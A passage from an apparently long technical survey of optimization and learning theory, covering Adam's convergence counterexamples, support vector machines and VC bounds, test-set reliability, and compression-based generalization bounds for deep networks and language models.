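Reddi and colleagues had proved that Adam can fail for any β₁ < √β₂, using problems in which a large slope appears less often as the memories get longer. In one of their experiments, the slope was 1,010 once in every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, Adam again went to the worst point. They were concerned about such cases because, in practice, some batches produce large, informative gradients, but only rarely.

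### AMSGrad, and why practitioners kept Adam

Reddi and colleagues proposed a small repair, *AMSGrad*, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current one. The divisor can't fall, so the steps can't grow, and the cancellation in the proof is valid. The table applies AMSGrad to the example with δ = 0.3 and β₁ = β₂ = 0. Moves are in units of the step size, after the first cycle and away from the ends of the interval.

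| Method | Slope 2.3 | Slope −1 | Slope −1 | Net move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2.3 left | 1 right | 1 right | 0.3 left |
| Adam | 1 left | 1 right | 1 right | 1 right |
| AMSGrad | 1 left | 0.43 right | 0.43 right | 0.13 left |

AMSGrad's average regret provably falls to zero on convex problems. The first proof required β₁ to decrease over time, although people normally keep it constant. Heilman and Mohanty report that a proof from 2020 removed this requirement when β₁ < √β₂. AMSGrad also did better than Adam in Reddi and colleagues' own tests on small image classifiers.

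Practitioners mostly kept using Adam anyway. Google's BERT used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used 0.9 and 0.95, the last two with *AdamW*, a variant that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. All four models were successful, though their settings fall in the region β₁ < √β₂ that the 2018 theorem covers (√0.95 is about 0.975). *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, notes that the ICLR conference gave the refutation a best-paper award in 2018 and Adam its Test of Time award in 2025.

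At such settings, for example β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that x in the three-slope example drifts the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.0027. This limits the average regret to about 0.002 per round. Examples with rarer, larger slopes can do more damage, but this would affect training only if the training set resembled them.

### Two theorems from 2026 that do not conflict

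In 2026 one paper extended the failure to all settings, and another proved that Adam converges without modification. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that the two kinds of result choose things in a different order:

- *Heilman and Mohanty:* for every β₁ and β₂, there exists a convex problem on which the average regret does not tend to zero.
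- *Zhang and colleagues:* for every problem in a broad class, there exists a threshold such that Adam gets to or near a stationary point if β₂ is above it and β₁ < √β₂.

Both can hold because they differ in whether β₂ or the problem is chosen first. In the three-slope example with β₁ = 0, if β₂ is first fixed at 0.95, an adversary can choose δ = 0.03, and x goes to the wrong end. If δ is first fixed at 0.03, the engineer can choose β₂ = 0.99, and x goes to −1, the correct end. Engineers are normally in the second situation, since they have a dataset before they tune the optimizer.

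Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers smooth losses, convex or not, on a fixed dataset divided into n batches. Weights can take any value, but the combined size of the batch gradients must be at most a fixed multiple of the full gradient's size, plus a constant. If that constant is zero, every batch gradient vanishes wherever the full gradient does, as can happen when a network fits all its examples. The smallest expected gradient in the first T steps then falls roughly as log T/√T. If the constant is positive, the theorem guarantees only that Adam gets near a stationary point, and nearer if β₂ is closer to 1.

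*A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) had already shown that unmodified Adam can converge, but it assumed bounded gradients. Zhang and colleagues object that this assumption rules out one kind of failure, in which the weight and its gradient diverge to infinity. In their example, the loss curves upwards for one batch and downwards for the others. The average loss is a simple bowl, but Adam still diverges in this way when β₁ and β₂ are small.

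Their convergence theorem guarantees that a safe setting of β₂ exists, but it does not yet show that the default used in actual training runs is safe. The theorem requires 1 − β₂ to shrink as 1/n⁵, where n is the number of batches, so with ten times as many batches it must be 100,000 times smaller. A set of 60,000 images in batches of 128 has n = 469, which makes 1/n⁵ about 1 in 20 trillion, whereas the default 1 − β₂ is 1 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is necessary.

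The threshold rises as batches get smaller, which suggests using a larger β₂ for small batches. This qualitative advice has more support. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters in which the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above.

Heilman and Mohanty criticize the divergence example in Zhang and colleagues' paper. In the version they discuss, each loss joins a straight line to a quadratic, and the two pieces meet only if one constant equals 1. The proof covers only that case, and one of its conditions seems to exclude some values of β₁ and β₂. They think the problems can be fixed and suggest a replacement. Another version of the paper uses plain quadratics, so it has no such gap, and claims divergence only for a limited region of settings. Neither problem affects the convergence theorem.

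Heilman and Mohanty extend the counterexample to two newer optimizers, AdamW and *Muon*. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and keeps the directions of the averaged gradient but discards its magnitudes. For a single number, only the sign of the averaged gradient is left, so Muon takes one step left and two steps right per cycle, as in the calculation by hand. This is again a worst-case result, and a one-number problem doesn't test anything distinctive about Muon.

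### Training at the edge of stability

The proofs of the regret theorems require the step size to shrink over time. In practice, engineers often choose a step size α that breaks another classical condition, which is that the curvature of the loss must stay below 2/α. On the quadratic loss λx²/2, whose curvature is λ, gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − αλ at every step. If λ is above 2/α, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began.

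In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that when they trained networks by gradient descent, using the full training set at every step, the largest curvature of the loss rose to about this limit, 2/α, and stayed around there. At this *edge of stability* the loss may rise on individual steps, but it still falls over longer periods. The following year they found the same pattern in Adam, with the curvature measured after Adam's rescaling. Adam's limit is 2(1 + β₁)/(α(1 − β₁)), or 38/α for β₁ = 0.9.

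Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, attribute the pattern to feedback through v. When the steps are too long for the curvature, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow, which raises v and shortens the steps. When the steps are short, the gradients shrink, v decays and the steps lengthen again. They track the curvature along the direction Adam moves, scaled so that the limit is 2.

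Their result depends on the loss. For a quadratic that curves in only one direction, with momentum (β₁ above zero) and the default settings, the scaled curvature cannot stay below about 1.99 permanently if it is free to rise far enough. If it goes above 2, it comes back down when position and momentum reinforce each other, but when they oppose each other it can stay above 2 while the weight still approaches the minimum. For general losses, the theorem covers only β₁ = 0 and shows that the scaled curvature can't stay clearly above or below 2 forever.

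That general theorem requires that the curvature be bounded everywhere, that the gradient grow without limit far from the origin, and that no stationary point be flat in any direction. The two-weight loss (1 − w₁w₂)² from the previous section violates all three conditions, since its minima form a curve that extends to infinity. The evidence for real networks is therefore experimental. Fong and Yang found long stretches of training, in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium, in which successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions while the loss kept falling. Averaging successive weights gave a smoother and usually lower loss, which suggests that the weights bounce across a valley while drifting slowly along it. There is still no proof for momentum beyond quadratics or for training on random batches, which is how people train language models.

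### What this means for assurance

Even before it was refuted, the 2015 theorem gave no reason to trust a network trained with Adam, because it applied only to convex losses and the network's loss was not convex. The refutation did not make any trained network worse, and the evidence for Adam was still its record in experiments.

The counterexamples were just as poor a guide to when Adam would fail in practice. They show that for each setting there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge, which is a good reason not to promise convergence on every problem, but they don't show that a given dataset is such a problem. According to Zhang's thesis, Adam does worse than gradient descent on simple random quadratics but consistently better than SGD on transformers, and existing theory explains neither result well.

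The counterexamples are still useful because they show what kind of failure to look for. If rare batches carry large and important gradients, a training run could settle at a poor solution, and its loss curve would level off just as it does in a successful run. Repeating the run with a larger β₂ or a different optimizer could reveal that a lower loss was possible.

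## Support vector machines and the bounds that came with them

The theorems so far have mostly concerned the loss on the training data, but people use a model on data it has not seen. Support vector machines (SVMs), the convex method in LeCun's comparison, also came with upper bounds on the error rate for new examples. They were a leading method until about 2012, when a convolutional network with no useful bound of this kind won the main image recognition contest by almost eleven percentage points.

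### Why the training error is not enough

Suppose someone fixes a model before looking at any data and then checks it on n examples. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each example is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the model's true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, the observed and true error rates differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

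√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points.

The limit does not apply to the training error, because training picks the model for its success on those same examples. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes an extreme case, a "notebook classifier" that stores the labels of its training examples and gives every other input one fixed label. Its training error is zero, but if the two classes are equally common, it gets half of all new examples wrong.

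One remedy is a limit that holds for every model training could have picked. If there are N such models, the chance that at least one has a misleading training error is at most N times the chance for a single model, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2N/δ). The lecture notes on the blog Windows on Theory present the resulting bound as the most basic one on the generalization gap. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, going from one model to 2¹⁰⁰ raises the limit for 10,000 examples from 1.4 percentage points to 6.

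In 1984 Leslie Valiant turned this kind of reasoning into a definition of learning. A family of models is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose error rate is at most ε. The algorithm must do this whichever member of the family produced the labels and whatever distribution the inputs come from. Its running time and the number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. For a finite family of N models, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough if the algorithm finds a model that fits them all. A model with an error rate above ε fits n examples with probability below e^(−εn), so with that many examples, the probability that any such model fits them all is at most δ. For N = 2¹⁰⁰, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 7,231 examples are enough. Finding a model that fits them may still be slow, as hardness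 results like Blum and Rivest's show.

### VC dimension and Vapnik's bound

Counting models fails even for the perceptron, because a line can have infinitely many positions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways a family of models can label a set of points. A family *shatters* a set if its members can produce every possible labelling of the points into two classes. The *VC dimension*, h, is the size of the largest set the family can shatter. Lines in a plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four (if the four form a square, for example, no line can produce the XOR labelling), so h = 3. For flat boundaries in d dimensions, h is d + 1, so it is 785 for images of 784 pixels.

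The VC dimension of a family of classifiers can exceed its number of parameters. Burges gives the example of a family that labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx). It has one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably spaced points, each possible labeling is produced by some value of α.

Vapnik's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, for every model in the family at once:

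true error − training error ≤ √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n).

With n = 60,000, the size of a standard training set of handwritten digits, and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.31 for h = 1,000 and about 0.76 for h = 10,000. So a model from the smaller family that makes no training errors has a true error rate of at most 31%, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common classes. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about four million examples. With 60,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous once h passes about 22,000.

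The bound is loose partly because it covers the worst distribution and the worst model in the family. A large h also doesn't mean that a method will do badly. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, can perform well even though its VC dimension is infinite. Burges also objects to the name "guaranteed risk", which some researchers used for the training error plus the bound, because the bound holds only with a certain probability.

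Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* presented *structural risk minimization*, a way to use such bounds, and illustrated it on zip codes. The method arranges families of models in a nested sequence with growing h, trains the best model in each, and keeps the one with the smallest sum of training error and bound. The chosen family must be large enough to contain a good model but small enough for the training error to be a useful guide. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes this trade-off as the dominant paradigm of supervised learning before deep networks.

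### Maximum margins and kernels

In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) recalls that in 1991 everybody in the group at Bell Labs was working on neural networks. Bernhard Boser, who had three months left there, decided to implement an algorithm Vapnik had devised in the 1960s.

When one line separates two classes, many others do too, and the perceptron stops at the first one it reaches. Vapnik's algorithm picks the line furthest from the nearest examples. It minimizes ½‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The nearest examples then lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. If the only examples are the number 1, labelled positive, and the number 2, labelled negative, the solution is w = −2 and b = 3, so the boundary is at 1.5 and the margin is 0.5. The examples that determine the boundary are the *support vectors*. Removing any other example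 does not move the boundary.

Real data seldom separates cleanly, so Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, let examples fall short of the margin at a price. In what is now the usual form, an SVM minimizes

½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is the amount by which y(w·x + b) falls short of 1 on example i, and C is a penalty that the user sets. Minimizing the number of training errors would have been more natural, but Cortes and Vapnik noted that this problem is NP-complete in general. The sum of the shortfalls makes it a *quadratic program*, with a convex quadratic objective and linear constraints. They kept convexity, in other words, by changing what training optimizes.

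All this still produces only flat boundaries. After the first successes, Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs as extra features. Guyon proposed doing this with the *kernel trick*, which came from another 1960s method. Vapnik resisted at first because the trick's inventors had belonged to a competing team at the same institute. Boser tried it anyway, and *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) presented the result.

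The trick works because an SVM uses its inputs only through dot products. One can therefore replace u·v with a *kernel* K(u, v), which equals the dot product of two much longer lists but can be computed without writing them out. For inputs of two numbers, K(u, v) = (u·v)² is the dot product of (u₁², √2·u₁u₂, u₂²) with the same list for v. If XOR's inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the middle entry is √2 when they agree and −√2 when they differ, so a flat boundary now separates the classes. The kernel includes every product of two inputs, so nobody had to pick out the useful one beforehand. For images of 16 × 16 pixels, Burges calculates that (u·v)⁴ corresponds to a list of 183,181,376 entries, yet computing it takes only 256 multiplications, some additions and two squarings.

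### What the theorems covered

A flat boundary in 183 million dimensions has a VC dimension one higher than that, so Vapnik's bound is vacuous. For the popular Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the distance between two inputs, the VC dimension can be infinite. Bounds that use the margin avoid this problem. Let R be the largest length of an input and g the margin, both measured in the space of the longer lists. Burges quotes a theorem of Vapnik's that applies to boundaries through the origin that separate the data. It implies that the expected error rate is at most the average of (R/g)²/n over random training sets. The same ratio, R/g, appears in the perceptron theorem, and neither formula includes the dimension. If R = 1 and g = 0.1 on every training set, the expected error rate with 10,000 examples is at most 1%.

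Another bound replaces (R/g)² with the number of support vectors. Suppose we remove one training example, retrain, and test on the removed example. If it was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the example is still classified correctly, so only support vectors can be misclassified. Averaged over training sets, the error rate of an SVM trained on n − 1 examples is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n.

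Cortes and Vapnik compared this limit with experience. They trained one classifier per digit on 7,300 images from the US Postal Service, using polynomial kernels. Raising the degree from 2 to 7 multiplied the number of dimensions more than 100 million times, but the average number of support vectors rose only from 127 to 190, and the overall test error stayed between 4.2% and 4.7%. On the larger set of 60,000 digits, the ten classifiers had between 989 and 2,765 support vectors each, which gives limits from 1.6% to 4.6%. Their actual error rates on the test set were between 0.14% and 0.63%. The limits are six to twelve times too high, but far from vacuous. (Strictly, the theorem concerns the average number of support vectors over many training sets, and Cortes and Vapnik used the number from one.)

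For a kernel and penalty fixed in advance, training provably reaches the optimum of its objective, and the expected error is provably small if the margin is typically wide or there are few support vectors. Nobody had proved that either condition would hold on a given problem. Burges writes that no theory guaranteed high accuracy for any family of SVMs, and that the original argument for SVMs as structural risk minimization was flawed because the nested families depended on the data.

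The theorems also left the kernel, its settings and C to the user. Burges calls the kernel "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters". In practice, people trained SVMs with several combinations of these choices and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, much as they would choose the number of hidden units in a network.

### How SVMs displaced neural networks

SVMs owed their popularity to test results as well as theorems. In two weeks, Cortes and Vapnik trained one kind of SVM for a benchmark at Bell Labs, without preprocessing the images. Its error rate on 10,000 test digits was 1.1%, the same as that of LeNet4, a convolutional network that its designers had refined through a series of experiments. The benchmark's organizers found this remarkable because the SVM used no information about the geometry of images, and would have done as well if someone had scrambled the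 pixels of every image in the same way.

In 1998 Burges listed applications including speaker identification, face detection and text categorization, and reported that SVMs matched or clearly beat competing methods in most cases. In 2000 the organizers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated positively.

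### ImageNet, 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The main score was the *top-5 error*, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Teams using SVMs on hand-designed features won in 2010 and 2011, with errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with convolutional networks, which had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

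The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, did not strictly use an SVM. It described each image by hand-designed statistics called Fisher vectors and trained linear classifiers on them with the passive-aggressive algorithm, a relative of the SVM that is also based on a margin but processes one example at a time. As with LeCun's toys, the biggest difference between the two entries was that only the winner learned its features. The SVM's insensitivity to scrambled pixels had impressed people in the 1990s, but it now looked like a weakness, since a convolutional network exploits the relationships between neighbouring pixels.

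The size of the dataset was also a problem for kernel methods, because they compare training examples in pairs, and 1.2 million images make 720 billion pairs. In 1998 Burges had listed training with millions of support vectors as an unsolved problem. Linear classifiers like the Tokyo team's avoid these comparisons, but they can't improve their features. According to Windows on Theory, there is no useful way to apply more computation to a kernel method when the data is fixed, whereas making a deep network bigger or training it for longer often improves it.

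Krizhevsky's network had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million examples. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so Vapnik's bound gave no useful guarantee here, and the evidence for the network was its score on the test set.

### Vapnik's objections

At a 2015 conference in Berlin, which Lipton reported on in KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?*, Vapnik granted that deep learning performed impressively but said it had the flavour of brute force. He also did not consider it science, because it distracted from understanding the mechanism of learning. He compared people who engineer practical solutions to violinists, who can play beautifully without knowing how to build a Stradivarius.

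In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vladimir Vapnik made a more technical complaint. He called deep architectures a "fantasy" that did not follow from the mathematics, and cited the representer theorem, by which the best solution is a shallow network. He also thought it should be possible to match deep networks with a hundredth of the training data.

The appeal to the representer theorem is weak. The theorem gives the form of the best solution for a given kernel, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, but it does not help anyone find a kernel that suits photographs. Vapnik nearly conceded this in the same interview when he complained that textbook learning theory takes the set of candidate functions as given, even though constructing a good set is the hardest part of the problem. Deep networks were one answer to that problem, though Vapnik did not like it. The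 objection about data is stronger, because a child does not need over a million labelled photographs, as the 2012 network did.

### What a held-out test set guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality applies to test error, though not to training error, as long as nobody used the test examples to build the model, because the model is then independent of them. With 10,000 test examples, the measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence, whether the model is an SVM, a deep network or a set of handwritten rules. The interval is narrower for low error rates. Cortes and Vapnik's SVM made 110 errors in 10,000, which puts its true error rate between about 0.9% and 1.3%.

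Vapnik's bound for a VC dimension (h) of 1,000 was 31 points with six times as many examples. MIT's course *Statistical Learning Theory and Applications* calls generalization bounds "quantitatively meaningless but qualitatively useful", on the grounds that measuring error on data not used for training is easier and better.

So anyone who has to vouch for the accuracy of one finished model gave up very little. The loss was greater for someone who wants to know in advance how many examples will be enough, or to approve a training procedure rather than each model it produces. Vapnik's bound covers every model in the family, so it still holds after retraining, while a test result applies only to the model tested. At realistic values of h, though, the bound only capped the error rate at 31% or 76%. Losing the bounds based on support vectors was more serious, because they could cap it at a few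 percent without any data being set aside.

### Reused test sets and changed distributions

A test set becomes less reliable when people use its scores to decide what to try next, because the models they choose are no longer independent of the test examples. Testing many models has a smaller effect if all of them are ready before anyone sees a score. With 1,000 such models, the limit for all of them at once rises only from 1.4 points to 2.3.

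In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case, a contest with two classes, 10,000 test examples and a public score. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of answers produced by coin flips, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote. Each set then scores only slightly above 50%, but the vote scores about 60%. On new data the vote is right half the time, so its score is too high by about ten percentage points.

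The other limit is the i.i.d. assumption. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, much more than chance can explain.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the images whose labels annotators had confirmed most often, the drop disappeared. Overuse of the old test sets was probably not the cause. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the gains of recent models should have shrunk on the new ones, but the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

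A classifier's accuracy can drop 11 points on a careful copy of its test set. It may drop further in a hospital or on a road, and the size of that drop cannot be calculated from the original 10,000 examples. The older theory would not have helped, because Vapnik's bound and the margin bounds also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the original examples.

### Bounds as a guide to design

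Defenders of the theory have a good reply to the complaint about useless numbers, that the bounds were valuable for the algorithms they inspired. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes the field as purely theoretical until the 1990s, when SVMs made it a tool for creating practical algorithms. The history mostly supports this. Decades before anyone tried a boundary in a billion dimensions, Vapnik had a bound that depended on support vectors and not on dimension, which gave a reason to expect that such a boundary could work. Guyon's account also credits luck and borrowed ideas, above all the kernel trick.

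Burges tested the reply by varying the width of a Gaussian kernel on 10,000 training digits and comparing two bounds with the measured test error. The VC bound, estimated from the margin, was about 100 times too high. But it was lowest where the test error was lowest, and in repeats with other digits, minimizing it almost always gave a squared width within a factor of two of the best. The bound based on support vectors was much closer to the true error but was no use for choosing the width, because it had no minimum in the range tested.

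## Generalization bounds for deep networks

Vapnik's bound was vacuous for deep networks. An experiment published in 2016 showed that the problem was the kind of bound, not just a lack of better mathematics to tighten it.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with labels picked at random from its ten classes. A network with about 1.65 million weights fitted every random label, even though the labels had nothing to do with the images. The researchers kept the step size and all other settings the same as for the true labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They got almost the same result with a larger network on ImageNet.

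| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Any bound on the generalization gap that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples has the same value for both CIFAR-10 networks. The network with random labels has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large and cannot rule out a 90% error rate for the other network.

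The VC dimension leads to the same result. If a family of networks can produce every labelling of the n training examples, its VC dimension is at least n, and Vapnik's bound is at least 1.3, or 130 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a small network can do this. One hidden layer of ReLU units with 2n + d weights is enough for n examples of d numbers each, which is about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10. The proof reduces each image to a single number, sorts the images by that number, and places the threshold of one hidden unit just below each. The first image activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. One can then set the output weights in order, each fitting one more label without changing the outputs for earlier images.

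*Regularization* means discouraging a network from fitting noise, for example by penalizing large weights. It helps, but it can't be the main reason why the networks in the table generalize, although it was a common explanation for good test results. Those networks used none of the usual regularization techniques, and adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped copies of the images raised the CIFAR-10 test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

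### The limits of uniform convergence

Vapnik's bound is a *uniform convergence* bound, which holds for every model in a family at once. One way to make such bounds useful is to restrict the family to the models that gradient descent reaches. After 2016, researchers derived many bounds of this kind, usually from the size of the weights or how far training had moved them.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how these bounds change with the amount of data. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until it classified 99% of the training set by a wide margin. In their measurements, ten times as many examples cut the test error to about 37% of its previous value but made the bounds nearly five times larger. More data moved the weights further from their starting values, which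 outweighed the benefit of a larger n. The problem was less severe with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for one possible cause, that networks have unusually wide margins only around their training points.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no amount of shrinking the family helps. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. In a version with 100 training examples, each input consists of a signal, which always points towards the correct class, and 100,000 random noise values. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the weights to the sum of each training input multiplied by its label, so the weights contain the noise from every training example.

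- *On a new example*, with suitable scaling, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct class, and the noise adds or subtracts about 1. The classifier makes a mistake about once in 26,000 examples.
- *On a training example*, the example's own noise matches the noise in the weights, which adds another 32.
- *On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed*, that 32 becomes −32. The score is about −28, so the classifier gets all 100 reversed examples wrong.

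Reversing the noise in a sample produces an equally likely sample. For any sample, the family of trained classifiers includes one trained on the version with reversed noise, which misclassifies every example in the original sample but almost never errs on new data. A bound that holds for the whole family must allow for this gap of nearly 100 percentage points between error on the sample and error on new data, even though every classifier in the family is accurate on new data.

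Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover training with explicit regularization. In 2020 Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy replied that one can still use uniform convergence indirectly, by applying it to a simplified stand-in for the trained model and separately bounding the difference between the two. In the example above, setting the noise weights to zero gives a stand-in that is simpler and at least as accurate.

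### Bounds based on description length

The basic bound for N models, from the previous section, divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among them. The shares can also be unequal. Before seeing the data, someone fixes a code that describes each possible model by a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. A model whose string has L bits gets the share δ/2^L, and for any such code the shares add up to at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model at once,

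R ≤ R̂ + Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Here R is the expected loss on new data, R̂ is the average loss on the n training examples, and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate.

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, writing out ten million weights at 32 bits each takes 320 million bits, and the square-root term is about 10.5, which makes the bound vacuous. If someone can describe the same network in 100,000 bits, the term is about 0.19. The number of weights affects the bound only through the length of the description.

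This bound can distinguish the two CIFAR-10 networks. Running a network that memorized random labels on its training images recovers those labels, so any description of the network must contain them. Encoding 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which gives a bound of 107%. A network that learned from the true labels may have a much shorter description.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models. The term L ln 2 becomes the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the distribution chosen after training is from one fixed beforehand. Dziugaite and Roy used such a bound in 2017 for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes. They added random noise to its weights and tuned the noise to make the bound small. The bound put the error rate at no more than 16.1%, while the measured rate was 3.4%. For random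 labels, the bound was correctly vacuous.

In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks with millions of weights and proved that their error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6%, a bound that *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites as surprisingly tight. By 2024 Lotfi's group had bounds for language models. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next *token* (a word, part of a word or character). The first bound, about 12 bits per token, was barely informative, since guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits.

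Marc Finzi and colleagues improved on this in 2025. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate their theorem, which limits the gap for a slightly smoothed version of the model to

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ reflects how much the loss varies, and C is roughly L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. Finzi's group shortened the description by rounding each weight to 4 bits. Developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of computation train on about 20 tokens per weight, so C is 4 ln 2/20, or 0.139, whatever the size of the model. With 50,257 possible tokens, the terms without Σ then add up to 2.0 *nats* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A description that grows in step with the number of weights cannot reduce that figure.

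### Coding a model by its teacher's selections

Qiu and colleagues describe the training process instead of the weights. They use two models, a student that the guarantee will cover and a teacher trained on real data.

1. The encoder and the decoder each hold a copy of the untrained student, with the same starting weights and the same random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches from its own predictions. Because the seed is shared, either side can generate the same series.
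3. The teacher accepts one candidate, under a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution instead of the student's.
4. The encoder records only the number of the accepted candidate. On average this takes little more than the KL divergence between teacher and student, in bits.
5. Both copies of the student train on that batch, and the process returns to step 2.

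The recorded numbers are a complete description of the final student, because the decoder can rebuild it from them without the teacher or the real data.

Suppose the student thinks that the next character is equally likely to be "a" or "b", and the teacher gives "a" a probability of 75%. Recording the character itself would take 1 bit. Recording the teacher's selection takes about 0.19 bits per character when batches are large enough to make the fixed overhead negligible, and it would take almost none if the two models agreed. In the experiments, recording the teacher's selections took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than recording the data. The bound requires only that the code exist, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without producing it. Producing it would have meant finding an acceptable candidate, which takes time that grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

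The bound tightens with scale because larger models learn more from each token. A larger student stays closer to its teacher, so fewer bits accumulate before it reaches a given loss. In ordinary training, the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights, but the description grows more slowly, so C falls. At 1 bit per weight, the two terms calculated above fall from 2.0 nats to 0.64. On web text split into characters, the certified gap was 0.26 nats for a student with 247 million weights, so the typical probability the student gives to the correct next character is at most 23% lower on new data than on the training data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gap would vanish with scale if the trend continued, but they are extrapolating from models with at most about a billion weights.

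### Bounds for fine-tuned models

Descriptions can be far shorter when training only adjusts an existing model. The original model counts as known in advance, so the code only has to describe the change.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from a model with 4 billion weights and trained a teacher in each of four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher by changing only a few numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below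 the student's measured accuracy. By their formula, with the 456,285 mathematics problems they used, a change that takes 6,000 bits to describe would lower the guarantee by about 7.6 points.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applied the method to judges, models that decide whether another model's responses are safe. Its most compact adjustment for a judge with 8 billion weights takes 80 bits, with 2 for each of 32 layers and 16 for a scale that all the layers share. By the formula above, 80 bits add about 19 percentage points to the bound on the error rate with the 792 examples of the paper's smallest dataset, and 1 point with the 300,567 examples of its largest, BeaverTails. Standard fine-tuning needed at least 800,000 bits on BeaverTails, which add 96 points or more. With a somewhat tighter formula, the upper bounds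 on the error rates of five compact judges on BeaverTails ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. The compact judges were 2.1 to 6.7 points less accurate on test data than judges trained with standard fine-tuning.

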